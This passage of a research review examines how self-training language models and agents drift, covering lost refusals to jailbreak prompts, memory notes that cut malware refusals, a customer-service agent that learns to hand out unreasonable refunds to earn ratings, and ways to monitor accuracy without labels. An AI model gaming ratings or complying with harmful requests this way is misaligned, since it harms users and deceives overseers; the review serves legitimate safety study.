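Growing competence could explain much of the increase. On ordinary computer tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 13.0 to 40.5 percent in a code editor and from 4.4 to 31.8 percent in a word processor. An agent that finishes more tasks will also finish more unsafe ones, even if it is just as cautious as before. To test whether the agent also became less cautious, researchers could compare the earlier and later versions only on hazards that both can reach. Either way, the user is less safe, because the earlier agent's incompetence had kept it from completing some unsafe tasks.

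The percentages are also based on few cases, about 14 per category on average. Not every category got worse. Unsafe actions involving captchas, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors, fell from 44.4 to 12.5 percent. The overall increase and the lost refusals are better evidence than the more striking phishing figure.

### Majority votes and harmful requests

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) tested majority voting, which rewards models for agreeing with themselves. Absolute Zero and SEAgent don't use this kind of reward. The team trained five Qwen and Llama instruct models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on AMC competition problems, using 64 votes per question. These models had already learned to follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. Before and after training, the team sent each model three sets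 of jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. A separate model judged how many of the responses were harmful.

Training on mathematics alone changed the share of harmful responses by at most 6 percentage points, in either direction, in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt set. In the remaining combination, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's share fell from 35 to 5 percent. The reward from the majority vote would have been the same if the share had risen instead.

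These runs may have been too mild to reveal much drift. They passed over fewer than a hundred problems about 24 times, and training on a small set tends to stop changing a model once its answers have settled. The runs also used LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters. A larger and more varied set of questions would be a harder test. Still, the only direct measurements of plain majority voting on mathematics show no general loss of refusals.

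The results changed when the team mixed other prompts into the mathematics training questions. In one series they added jailbreak prompts, and in another, 50 ordinary instructions from a public collection. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses to JailbreakV-28k, one of the three prompt sets.

| Model | Before training | Mathematics only | With jailbreak prompts | With ordinary instructions |
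|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 27 | 24 | 5 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 22 | 21 | 10 | 25 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 9 | 7 | 2 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Adding harmful requests mostly made the models refuse more, and adding harmless instructions made all five comply more with harmful requests. Khattar and colleagues attribute both results to the sharpening described earlier. If a model mostly refuses the jailbreak prompts, refusal wins the majority votes and becomes more frequent. The model mostly complies with ordinary instructions, so compliance wins those votes, and the model then also complies more often with requests it should refuse.

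But sharpening the dominant behaviour doesn't explain every result. Before training, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct gave harmful responses 74 percent of the time on a set of jailbreak prompts originally written to defeat Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After training it never did, even though compliance had been its dominant behaviour.

When a response contained no number, the program used its last token as the answer. Refusals tend to end in the same stock phrase, while harmful responses end in many different ways. If 17 of 64 responses are refusals with the same ending and the other 47 each end differently, refusal wins the vote with about a quarter of the responses. Khattar and colleagues use this to explain why refusals grew more strongly than harmful responses, and it would also account for the reversal. The improvement in safety therefore came partly from how refusals happen to be worded.

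All the mixtures also reduced the gain in mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 22.0 to 31.5 percent on the AMC problems when it trained on them alone, but fell to 18.1 percent when JailbreakV prompts were added and to 16.9 percent when ordinary instructions were added. In the training logs from the runs with jailbreak prompts, models reused stock phrases on unrelated problems. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct often wrote "this is a classic problem, and the answer is 0". Some of the apparent gain in safety may come from this damage, since a model that produces only stock phrases gives few harmful answers.

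The paper reports the mathematics-only accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct as 14.0 percent in one table and 11.0 percent in another, so gaps of two or three points are weak evidence of a real difference.

### Does self-training add anything to ordinary fine-tuning?

Ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, can weaken refusals even when every example is harmless. The declines in Absolute Zero may therefore come from further training on a narrow task rather than from self-evolution.

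The closest thing to a control experiment supports this objection. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the problems that Absolute Zero had solved correctly while training itself from the same starting model. The starting model's HarmBench safety score was 70.5 percent. Self-training by reinforcement learning lowered it to 63.5 percent, while fine-tuning the fresh copy lowered it to 52.25 percent, more than twice as large a drop.

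They suggest that the pressure of optimisation, rather than the data, may be the main cause. The experiment can't settle this, because both models underwent optimisation on self-generated tasks. It shows that self-training by reinforcement did less harm than one alternative, but not whether the same model would have kept its refusals after reinforcement learning on human-written problems with gold labels.

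Some evidence suggests that it would. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, examined Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters after reinforcement learning with correct answers in mathematics or code. On five sets of harmful prompts, they report that this training maintained or improved safety. They also offer a theoretical reason. Suppose a model can respond to a prompt in several ways. Let s be the probability that a given way is safe, g the probability that it earns the reward, and w = exp(g/β) the factor by which full optimisation multiplies its frequency before rescaling. Then

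change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w],

where Cov is the covariance and both quantities are averages over the starting model. If safety and success are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

Suppose a model refuses half the time and complies otherwise. If both responses earn the same reward, the split stays even. If only compliance earns a reward of 1 and β = 1, the odds of compliance rise by a factor of e, and refusals fall to 1/(1 + e), or 27 percent.

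The formula does not require the rewards to be correct, so it also applies to majority votes. It gives no reason to expect votes to be more harmful than gold labels if both are equally unrelated to safety. But it treats each prompt separately, and a model that trains only on mathematics receives no rewards on harmful requests. Any change in its refusals must come through the parameters shared across prompts, which the formula leaves out.

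The findings of Cho and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with the declines in Absolute Zero, which likewise used verified rewards on Qwen2.5 models. One possible reason is that Absolute Zero's model writes its own tasks, while Cho and colleagues used models trained on existing problems. Another is that the training runs they did themselves stopped early. The two teams also used different harmful prompts, so it is unclear from these studies which difference mattered. Both studies include a model trained from Qwen2.5-7B with public weights, and testing those two models on the same prompts would be an easy first step.

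No study appears to have tested whether label-free rewards cause more drift than correct ones. A proper test would train two copies of the same model on the same questions for the same number of steps, reward one by majority vote and the other by gold labels, and measure refusals throughout. Khattar and colleagues had no run with gold labels, and Shao and colleagues had none with majority votes. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares self-play with both gold-label reinforcement learning and ordinary fine-tuning, but its subject is reasoning performance.

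Voting carries one additional risk when the prompts are mixed. An answer key has no entry for a harmful request or an open-ended instruction, so a program that uses a key can give every response to such a prompt the same reward of zero and learn nothing from it. A majority vote can produce a label for any prompt from which the program extracts an answer, which is how the effects in the last two columns of the table arose. When Khattar and colleagues withheld all rewards unless the winning answer was a number, the jailbreak prompts no longer affected the refusals or mathematics of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, but the filter failed against prompts that an attacker could design to get around it.

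Self-evolution also makes the damage harder to notice. After ordinary fine-tuning, the developer can test the finished model before releasing it, but a self-evolving model may keep changing after its last test, on data that nobody selected. Even if each update does no more harm than ordinary fine-tuning, more harm can build up before anyone measures it.

### Changes without new parameters

An agent whose parameters are frozen can still drift through the notes and tools it keeps. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B-Instruct record strategies from its earlier software repairs. With those notes in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4 percent of requests for malicious software, down from 99.4 percent without them. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct behaved steadily for dozens of rounds, then issued an unreasonable refund, received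 a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. Agents that wrote and reused their own tools acted unsafely in about two thirds of test cases, averaged over eight models.

Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised its refusals only to 66.9 percent. In a follow-up, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report similar problems with memory and tools and describe safety reminders as "only superficial protection". The two studies share several authors, so the follow-up isn't an independent replication. The follow-up also found that agents that interacted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not clearly become less safe.

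### Intent drift and evaluator drift

Gong and colleagues use the term "safety-property erosion" for the weakening of a once reliable constraint. The lost refusals in Absolute Zero are a measured case, at least over a single training run. Gong and colleagues still consider it an open question whether protections survive long sequences of different updates.

Intent drift is a broader category, in which successive updates shift a system's priorities. Gong and colleagues give the example of a research agent that comes to favour publishable findings over independent replication. Experiments have shown that narrow training can change a model's behaviour well beyond the training task, but they say such results don't by themselves establish drift across updates. Researchers would also have to show that the altered priorities persist and influence later updates. The customer-service agent comes closest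 to showing this, since a single well-rated refund changed how it handled later requests, but its parameters never changed. Intent drift in a model trained on its own votes remains a proposed risk.

*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) argues that a model training without supervision of its intermediate reasoning may reinforce unsafe patterns of thought. A majority vote would allow this because it counts only final answers, but this is a possible mechanism rather than a measured effect.

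Evaluator drift is a change in the standard by which a system judges its own updates. Under a majority vote, the counting rule stays fixed, but the labels come from the changing model, so the same correct response can earn a reward early in training and none later. Lin and colleagues observed this narrow form of evaluator drift in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on problems where correct answers stopped winning votes.

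The risk may be greater when a model grades its own work, because an update can then make the grader more lenient. If the model approves 60 percent of its answers at first and 90 percent later, the average reward rises by 0.3 even if accuracy hasn't changed. Gong and colleagues warn that revising an evaluator on outputs it has already selected may reinforce its blind spots. They cite self-rewarding systems as examples of the feedback loop this would require, not as proof that it happens.

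An evaluator can also distort training without changing. Gong and colleagues note that language models used as judges are biased towards certain styles and answer positions. The rule in the jailbreak experiments that read the last token of each response likewise stayed the same throughout training, and it favoured responses that ended alike.

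## What can be known about accuracy without correct answers

A developer who trains a model on unlabelled questions can record every response, vote count and token probability. Researchers have proposed many ways to estimate accuracy from these records. Each method relies on an assumption that the records cannot fully confirm, and training on majority votes tends to undermine these assumptions.

### Two answer keys, one set of outputs

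No number calculated from a model's responses, such as average agreement or entropy, can show by itself whether the majority answers are right. Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions eight times each, and on every question seven of the eight responses agree. The majority answers would all be correct under one answer key and all wrong under the opposite key, but the responses, and any number calculated from them, would be the same in both cases.

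The first premise of this argument is that the number depends only on the questions and the model. It can be calculated using the model's internal activations, because the model is the same in both situations. The second premise is that both keys are compatible with everything else the developer knows. This is easier to dispute, because a mathematics question determines its own answer. Anyone who works through the counting example from the first section will reject a key that lists 27. But working out the answer independently of the model is an external check. Both keys remain possible to a developer who can't solve the question.

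*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) illustrates the problem using a classifier trained to tell images of 0 from images of 1. If the two labels swap meanings after training, every correct prediction becomes wrong, but the unlabelled images look the same as before.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result. Nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on a new population unless further assumptions determine the correct answers there, even with complete knowledge of a labelled population and unlimited unlabelled examples from the new one. An exact method for measuring any classifier's accuracy would also reveal the correct answers, because a user could change one prediction and see whether the accuracy rose or fell.

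They also show that no single method works for every kind of change. Suppose a medical test flags 90 percent of sick patients and 20 percent of healthy ones. In the labelled data, half the patients are sick, so the test flags 55 percent of patients and is right 85 percent of the time. At a new clinic it flags only 34 percent. If it still flags 90 percent of sick patients and 20 percent of healthy ones, then 20 percent of the new patients are sick and its accuracy is 82 percent. If instead flagged and unflagged patients are as likely to be sick as before, its accuracy is 86 percent. The unlabelled data from the new clinic fit both explanations.

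### What disagreement can prove

A developer can still detect change without correct answers. If agreement jumps within a few training steps, the model has changed, although the jump doesn't show whether it has improved.

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two experts who disagree cannot both be entirely correct, whereas complete agreement is possible at any level of accuracy. Suppose two judges answer 100 yes/no questions and disagree on 30. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of those 30, so at least one judge has made 15 or more mistakes and is at most 85 percent accurate.

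*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) shows that limits of this kind can trigger an alarm without any labels. The alarm has no false positives, because it goes off only when at least one judge must have fallen below the user's standard. But it can miss failures, and judges that make the same mistakes will not trigger it.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the accuracy of a model that takes a majority vote over its own responses. If each question has one correct answer, the share of responses that are correct cannot exceed the share that give the most common answer. The average majority-vote reward is therefore an upper limit on the average accuracy of those responses. If the average reward is 0.5, at most half of them are correct. Once training has raised it to 1, the limit is 100 percent and no longer rules out any level of accuracy.

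### Three judges with independent errors

A developer has to assume more to estimate accuracy than to put a bound on it. One long-standing assumption is that several judges make errors independently of one another. Steinhardt and Liang trace the formal version to Dawid and Skene (1979).

Take three judges who answer yes/no questions with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the first two agree at a rate of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74. The first and third agree at a rate of 0.66, and the second and third at 0.62.

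These three rates are enough to recover the accuracies. Let e = 2a − 1, where a is a judge's accuracy, so that a judge who guesses at random has e = 0. For any two judges with independent errors, twice their agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of their values of e. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Therefore

e₁² = (e₁e₂)(e₁e₃) / (e₂e₃) = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64,

which gives e₁ = 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two.

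But e₁ could also be −0.8. Judges with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would agree at exactly the same rates, so the method requires assuming that the judges beat chance. In practice, this assumption can be made by relying on the majority vote. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies Dawid and Skene's model to panels of language models, and identifies which estimated class means "yes" by matching the classes to the majority votes.

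Two judges aren't enough, because an agreement rate of 0.74 could come from accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, or from a perfect judge and one with an accuracy of 0.74. The calculation above also assumes that each judge is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. Steinhardt and Liang's method drops this assumption and allows more than two possible answers, but it still needs three sources of evidence that are independent once the true answer is known. With more judges, the covariance between each pair follows the same product pattern. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses this pattern to estimate all the accuracies efficiently.

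Known relations between answers can also reveal errors. Nothing is both a city and an animal, so if classifiers label an item as both, at least one label is wrong. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combined such constraints with agreement between classifiers to estimate accuracy. On four real data sets, the estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy, so the approach can work well when its assumptions hold approximately.

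### When the judges are wrong together

Suppose that all three judges are wrong on the same tenth of the questions, perhaps because they share a misconception, and behave as before on the rest. Their agreement rates rise to 0.766, 0.694 and 0.658. The table compares the resulting estimates with the true accuracies. The last column shows what the accuracies would be if all three judges were right on that tenth instead.

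| Judge | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy if all are wrong on the tenth | True accuracy if all are right on the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Second | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Third | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The agreement rates are identical in the two cases, but the estimates are nearly correct in one and 9 to 11 points too high in the other.

Shared errors also make a unanimous panel look more reliable than it is. Suppose yes and no are equally likely to be correct, and three judges, each 80 percent accurate, all answer yes. If their errors are independent, each vote multiplies the odds of yes by 4, so the odds are 64 to 1, a probability of about 98 percent. If the judges always give the same answer, the second and third votes add no information, and the probability is only 80 percent.

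Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, tested the assumption that models make errors independently. Six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, judged whether a passage was relevant to a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was correct. Two methods then inferred the true labels from the models' votes alone. One assumed independent errors, while the other estimated how strongly each pair of models tended to vote together and allowed that strength to vary with the true label.

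| Task | Accuracy assuming independence | Accuracy allowing dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Toxicity | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Summaries | 0.61 | 0.68 |

They also prove that adding judges doesn't always help. In one of their models, every judge beats chance, but on a fixed share of items most of them choose the wrong answer together. A method that assumes the judges err independently keeps making mistakes on those items, however many judges it uses.

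Allowing for dependence improved the labels, but a model of dependence is an assumption. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest checking it on a small labelled set. *CARE* (2026) takes a related approach, treating influences that judges share, such as a preference for long texts, as hidden factors. It reports more accurate combined judgments than majority voting. Neither method could use the votes alone to distinguish the last two columns of the earlier table.

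### How often different models share mistakes

Models from different companies can't be assumed to make independent errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

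Random choice is a low baseline for shared mistakes, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Even two people with no contact would share some mistakes. But when most voters choose the same wrong answer, the vote is wrong whether they copied each other or were each tempted by it.

Choosing models from different companies helped only a little, since having the same developer raised the rate of shared errors on HELM by about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, and pairs of more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistake. When a model marked a less accurate model's answers, the scores were inflated because it accepted the wrong answers they shared.

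*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern in a specialised subject, where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model at 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but 15 random guesses would include the correct option on about 98.7 percent of four-option questions, so this result is weak evidence for the paper's claim that the group collectively knew the answers.

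Other measurements give much lower figures. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6 percent of them. They conclude that such errors are mostly specific to one model.

The figures differ partly because the studies count different things. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, both are wrong on 10, and they give the same wrong answer on 6. Kim and colleagues would report 6 out of 10, or 60 percent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) would divide by the 30 questions that at least one model got wrong and report 20 percent. Tan and colleagues also include questions the second model gets right, and they count an error as shared only if the second model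 repeats it in every sample. Their questions also had open-ended answers, which can be wrong in more ways than a choice from a short list. A second model can therefore catch many of the first one's mistakes, but when both models agree, the chance of a shared error is too large to ignore.

### Why samples from one model are not separate judges

The responses in a majority vote all come from one model. Even though the program draws each response separately, most of them will be wrong together on a question where the model favours a wrong answer.

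Suppose a model answers yes/no questions. On 80 percent of them it answers correctly with probability 0.9, and on the other 20 percent it has a misconception and answers correctly with probability 0.1. Its true accuracy is 0.74. Two responses to the same question agree 82 percent of the time on both kinds of question. If a developer treats three responses as independent judges, the formula above gives each an accuracy of 0.90. The estimate would be the same if the misconception affected none of the questions or half of them.

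Real models' repeated answers to a question tend to agree less when the question is hard for the model, so agreement gives some information about accuracy. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) reports that a higher vote share goes with higher accuracy on short-answer problems in mathematics and trivia.

The relationship between agreement and accuracy can be weak, however. Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 responses from three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* The questions came from AIME and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Students in a computer science course collected the responses in batches of 50 per question. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

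The full GPT-4.1 model gave the most consistent answers. At least 80 percent of its responses matched on 77 percent of the GPQA results, but the majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. Overall, 52 percent of its majority answers were wrong, so selecting the high-agreement cases barely reduced the error rate. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini did better when prompted to reason step by step, with 28 percent of its high-agreement answers wrong.

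The students wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding repeated part of the comparison on 48 GPQA questions and recorded the versions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1-mini's did, 89 percent compared with 82 percent, though the majority answer was correct 48 percent of the time for both models. The repeat was too small to confirm the difference in how well agreement predicted correctness.

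Errors that a model repeats every time are the hardest to find from its own responses. Tan and colleagues tested a detector that measures how many different meanings appear among a model's responses, on both repeated errors and errors that vary between samples. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it rates a wrong answer as more suspect than a correct one, so guessing scores 0.5. The detector scored 0.82 to 0.92 on varying errors across four models and two sets of questions, but 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated errors. The low scores follow almost by definition, because repeated errors produce no variation to detect. Less predictably, on a set of science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more.

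### Using confidence to estimate accuracy

Another approach assumes that the link between confidence and accuracy stays the same on new questions. Garg and colleagues use labelled data to set a confidence threshold. If the model is right on 70 percent of the labelled questions, they choose the threshold that 70 percent of its confidence scores exceed. If 55 percent of its scores on new questions exceed the same threshold, they estimate its accuracy on those questions at 55 percent. In their tests on image and text classifiers, this was 2 to 4 times as accurate as earlier methods, though their proof implies that it must fail under some changes in the data.

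Some evidence from language models supports this assumption. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that GPT-4o's average confidence on a task's unlabelled examples correlated strongly with its performance on that task. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), about 300 labelled examples were enough to convert confidence into a usable probability for most models and benchmarks. When the adjusted confidence exceeded a chosen level, such as 90 percent, accuracy on about 1,000 test questions was usually at least that high. The models' parameters stayed fixed between calibration and testing in these studies. Ding's results for GPT-4.1 show that a fixed model can also be badly overconfident.

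### Using agreement between models to estimate accuracy

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that agreement between separate neural networks can track how accuracy changes on unfamiliar data. They plotted each network's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data, and did the same for the agreement rate of each pair of networks. On many image data sets, after a standard rescaling, both sets of points fell on nearly the same straight line. A developer can draw the agreement line without labels for the new data, then use it to predict accuracy on that data.

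For a network with 95 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, the agreement line predicts 88.6 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a newer counterpart to the CIFAR-10 photographs. The line fitted to true accuracies predicts 87.9 percent. Where agreement followed a straight line, the method's average error was at most 2 percentage points.

The pattern did not hold for images of cancer tissue from different hospitals, where neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line. This failure can at least be detected without labels, because the agreement points are scattered. But even when the agreement points fit a line well, that doesn't prove the accuracy line matches, since the match has been observed but isn't guaranteed.

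The evidence on language models is limited. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested large pretrained models after further training on vision and language tasks. Among copies of one pretrained model, agreement-on-the-line appeared reliably only when each copy started with a different random output layer. Copies that differ in other ways may be too similar for their agreement to be informative. The pattern could also appear among models pretrained on different data. The result does not cover models that generate long answers or train on their own votes.

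Both this method and the confidence threshold first need some labelled questions. They could help a developer extend a measurement from questions people can answer to harder ones, if the relationship they rely on still holds for the harder questions.

### How training on votes breaks the estimates

If majority-vote training makes every majority unanimous, the earlier model with a misconception on 20 percent of the questions will always give the majority answer, and its true accuracy will rise from 0.74 to 0.80. The estimate that treats its responses as independent will rise from 0.90 to 1.00, so it will overstate accuracy by 0.20, up from 0.16 before training.

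Training also removes differences in vote share between questions. Before training, a developer might treat an answer with a vote share of 0.4 as less reliable than one with a share of 0.8. Training can make both votes nearly unanimous, as the four-problem experiment by He and colleagues showed. If unanimity is equally common among right and wrong answers, it no longer helps to tell them apart. In Tan and colleagues' terms, sharpening turns varying errors into repeated ones, which their consistency-based detector could not find.

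A confidence threshold set before training fails for the same reason. If nearly all the scores on the training questions end up above it, the estimated accuracy approaches 100 percent, even if many of the answers are wrong. Setting a new threshold on labelled questions after training would help, but it might not be enough. Training on the votes directly raises confidence on the training questions and probably raises it less on the labelled ones, so the same score could correspond to different levels of accuracy in the two sets.

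Comparing two trained copies of the model has a similar weakness. If both copies start from the same model and train on the same questions, they will mostly settle on the same initial majority answers, so they would agree on wrong answers as well as right ones.

Asking a model how confident it is does not help measure accuracy if the model was trained to match its stated confidence to the vote. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to state a confidence that matches how often its answer appears among its own responses. If six of eight responses to the counting question ended in 27, the target for those six would be 75 percent, which would match the vote share but misstate the chance that 27 is correct.

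These predictions follow from sharpening, but the studies of agreement and confidence above did not measure how much the link weakens over a majority-vote run. In the DAPO collapses the link disappeared, and a developer who relied on agreement would have concluded that the model was nearly perfect.

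## Signals to watch when there are no correct answers

A developer can use a model's outputs to detect suspicious changes during training, even though, as the previous section explained, those outputs can't establish that its answers are right. Most of the signals below take little extra computation because the training program already has the responses needed to calculate them. The developer can record each signal for the starting model and at regular checkpoints (saved copies of the model), then look for changes that a healthy run would not produce.

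### Vote share and the self-assigned reward

The vote share is the fraction of responses to a question that give the most common answer. Its average over questions is the majority-vote reward, which rises whether the model settles on correct answers, wrong answers or an empty answer. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, the reward kept rising while accuracy on competition problems fell. The rewards also matched those from gold labels less and less often.

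A sudden jump in the reward, like the one in the DAPO collapse, is a better warning sign than a high reward. But the reward also rose quickly in the stable run on easy DAPO problems, so a jump is only a reason to check the other signals.

The vote share can also be misleading if the program ignores responses without a readable answer. If only 4 of 32 responses have a readable answer and 3 of those agree, the vote share is 75 percent, even though those 3 are only 9 percent of all responses.

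### Readable answers, length and repetition

The share of readable answers is the fraction of responses from which the program can extract a final answer. A fall means the model has stopped finishing its responses or using the required format. A rise helps explain early gains. If 67 percent of responses are readable and 60 percent of those are correct, pass@1 is 40 percent. Raising the readable share to 97 percent lifts pass@1 to 58 percent, even if the model gets no better at mathematics. The share can't be used to detect a fixed-answer collapse, because a model that answers every question with a boxed 1 still gives readable answers.

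Response length is the average number of tokens per response. One measure of repetition is the share of short word sequences that have already occurred in the same response. Both measures are most useful with confidence rewards, which can make responses very short or repetitive.

Shorter responses can also be a sign of progress. In the TTRL run on the easiest MATH-500 problems, the average response shrank by almost three quarters while accuracy nearly tripled. When responses get shorter, reading a few of them shows whether the model has dropped padding or reasoning.

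### Entropy and KL divergence

Majority-vote training lowered average token entropy faster than gold-label training did in experiments by He and colleagues. But entropy also fell while accuracy was improving, so a low value doesn't distinguish useful sharpening from harmful sharpening. Entropy doesn't always fall when something goes wrong, either. It stayed high in the failed TTRL runs on AIME 2024 and rose sharply late in the vote run by Wilson and colleagues. An unusual change in either direction is worth investigating, but no fixed threshold separates good runs from bad ones.

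KL divergence from the starting model is more clearly connected to collapse. As calculated earlier, a model that always answers 1 has a divergence of 4.6 over final answers if the starting model gave that answer 1 percent of the time. In the four-problem experiment by He and colleagues, the winning answers started with 7 to 15 percent of the votes, so ordinary sharpening gives a divergence of 1.9 to 2.7. Collapse and sharpening can give similar values on a single question, because 1 may have been a plausible answer from the start, but averaging over hundreds of questions should separate them better.

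KL divergence can't show whether a model has locked in a wrong answer, because an answer whose probability rises from 40 percent to certainty adds the same divergence whether it is right or wrong. Divergence measured over whole responses also includes changes in wording and format, which can cause false alarms. Measuring it only on mathematics gives little information about refusals, so a developer can also measure it on ordinary conversations and harmful requests. A rise there would show that behaviour is changing, but not whether the change is bad.

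### The same answer to unrelated questions

The most direct sign of a fixed-answer collapse is the same final answer recurring across unrelated questions. To measure this, a program can find the majority answer to each of several hundred questions and compute the share that match the most common one. For questions with two possible answers, *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026; not the GPT-4.1 study in the previous section) uses the difference between the two answers' shares, which is 0 when the answers are balanced and 1 when every question gets the same one. Ding counts a run as collapsed when the difference is above 0.5, which is a 75–25 split.

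The program can also measure this with two entropies, one within each question and one across all the answers pooled together. Suppose 64 questions have 64 different answers, and the model gives each answer with certainty. The entropy within each question is zero, but the pooled entropy is 6 bits. If the model answers 1 to every question, both are zero. Healthy sharpening lowers only the entropy within questions, so a fall in the pooled entropy is a warning sign.

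False alarms occur when some correct answers are much more common than others in the question set. If the correct answer to 80 percent of the questions is "no", a model that starts by answering "yes" and "no" equally often will repeat "no" more as it improves. Small whole numbers are also common answers to mathematics problems, so the starting model's repetition rate is a better baseline than zero.

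The measure misses useless rules that produce varied answers, such as copying a number from the question. Changing the question can expose some of these. If the limit in the counting example is raised to 200, a model that tries to solve the problem will change its answer, even if it ignores the overlap, but a model that copies the 9 will not. A model with a consistent misconception also passes this test, because the test only shows whether the answer depends on the question.

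### Flip rate and the extinction window

The flip rate is the share of questions whose majority answer changes from one vote to the next. Lin and colleagues treat a question's answer as contested if it changed in more than 30 percent of the last five comparisons, which means at least two.

The binomial table from earlier shows how the flip rate depends on the gap between two answers' shares. When the shares are 0.52 and 0.48, the less common answer wins 38 percent of votes with 64 rollouts, so consecutive votes disagree about 47 percent of the time. At 0.60 and 0.40, they disagree about 10 percent of the time. A falling flip rate therefore means that one answer's lead is growing, but it doesn't show whether that answer is wrong.

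In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, the flip rate peaked early and fell before pass@1 visibly dropped, so they call it a leading indicator. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, 41.1 percent of samples were correct while the flip rate was high and 3.3 percent after it fell. These figures probably cover only the questions that ended badly, since the model's overall pass@1 was 52.1 percent after training. Selecting those questions requires gold labels. The figures therefore don't show how often a falling flip rate is followed by the model locking in a wrong answer, and the paper gives no false-alarm or detection rate.

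False alarms are likely because a question produces the same pattern when the correct answer narrowly wins the vote. The flip rate also misses questions where a wrong answer has a large lead from the start, since their majority answer never changes.

Timing is another difficulty. With 500 questions and 8 per update, a question returns about every 62 updates. If the program compares a question's votes each time it returns, five comparisons take five of the run's 30 passes. The extinction window on MATH-500 lasted for roughly the first ten passes.

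Lin and colleagues tested the signal indirectly by using it to control training. Their method, TTRL-Guard, reduces the reward on contested questions and gives a small reward to minority answers that make up at least a quarter of the responses. It also skips most updates on questions that were once contested but now have a clear majority.

| Model, MATH-500 | Problems degraded, ordinary voting | Problems degraded, TTRL-Guard | Pass@1, ordinary voting | Pass@1, TTRL-Guard |
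|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 24.0% | 52.1% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 3.8% | 81.0% | 82.0% |

The improvement suggests that the flip rate carries useful information, but the interventions might help no matter which questions they are used on. For example, skipping updates slows sharpening on any question. Applying the same interventions to randomly chosen questions would settle this, but the paper doesn't report such a comparison.

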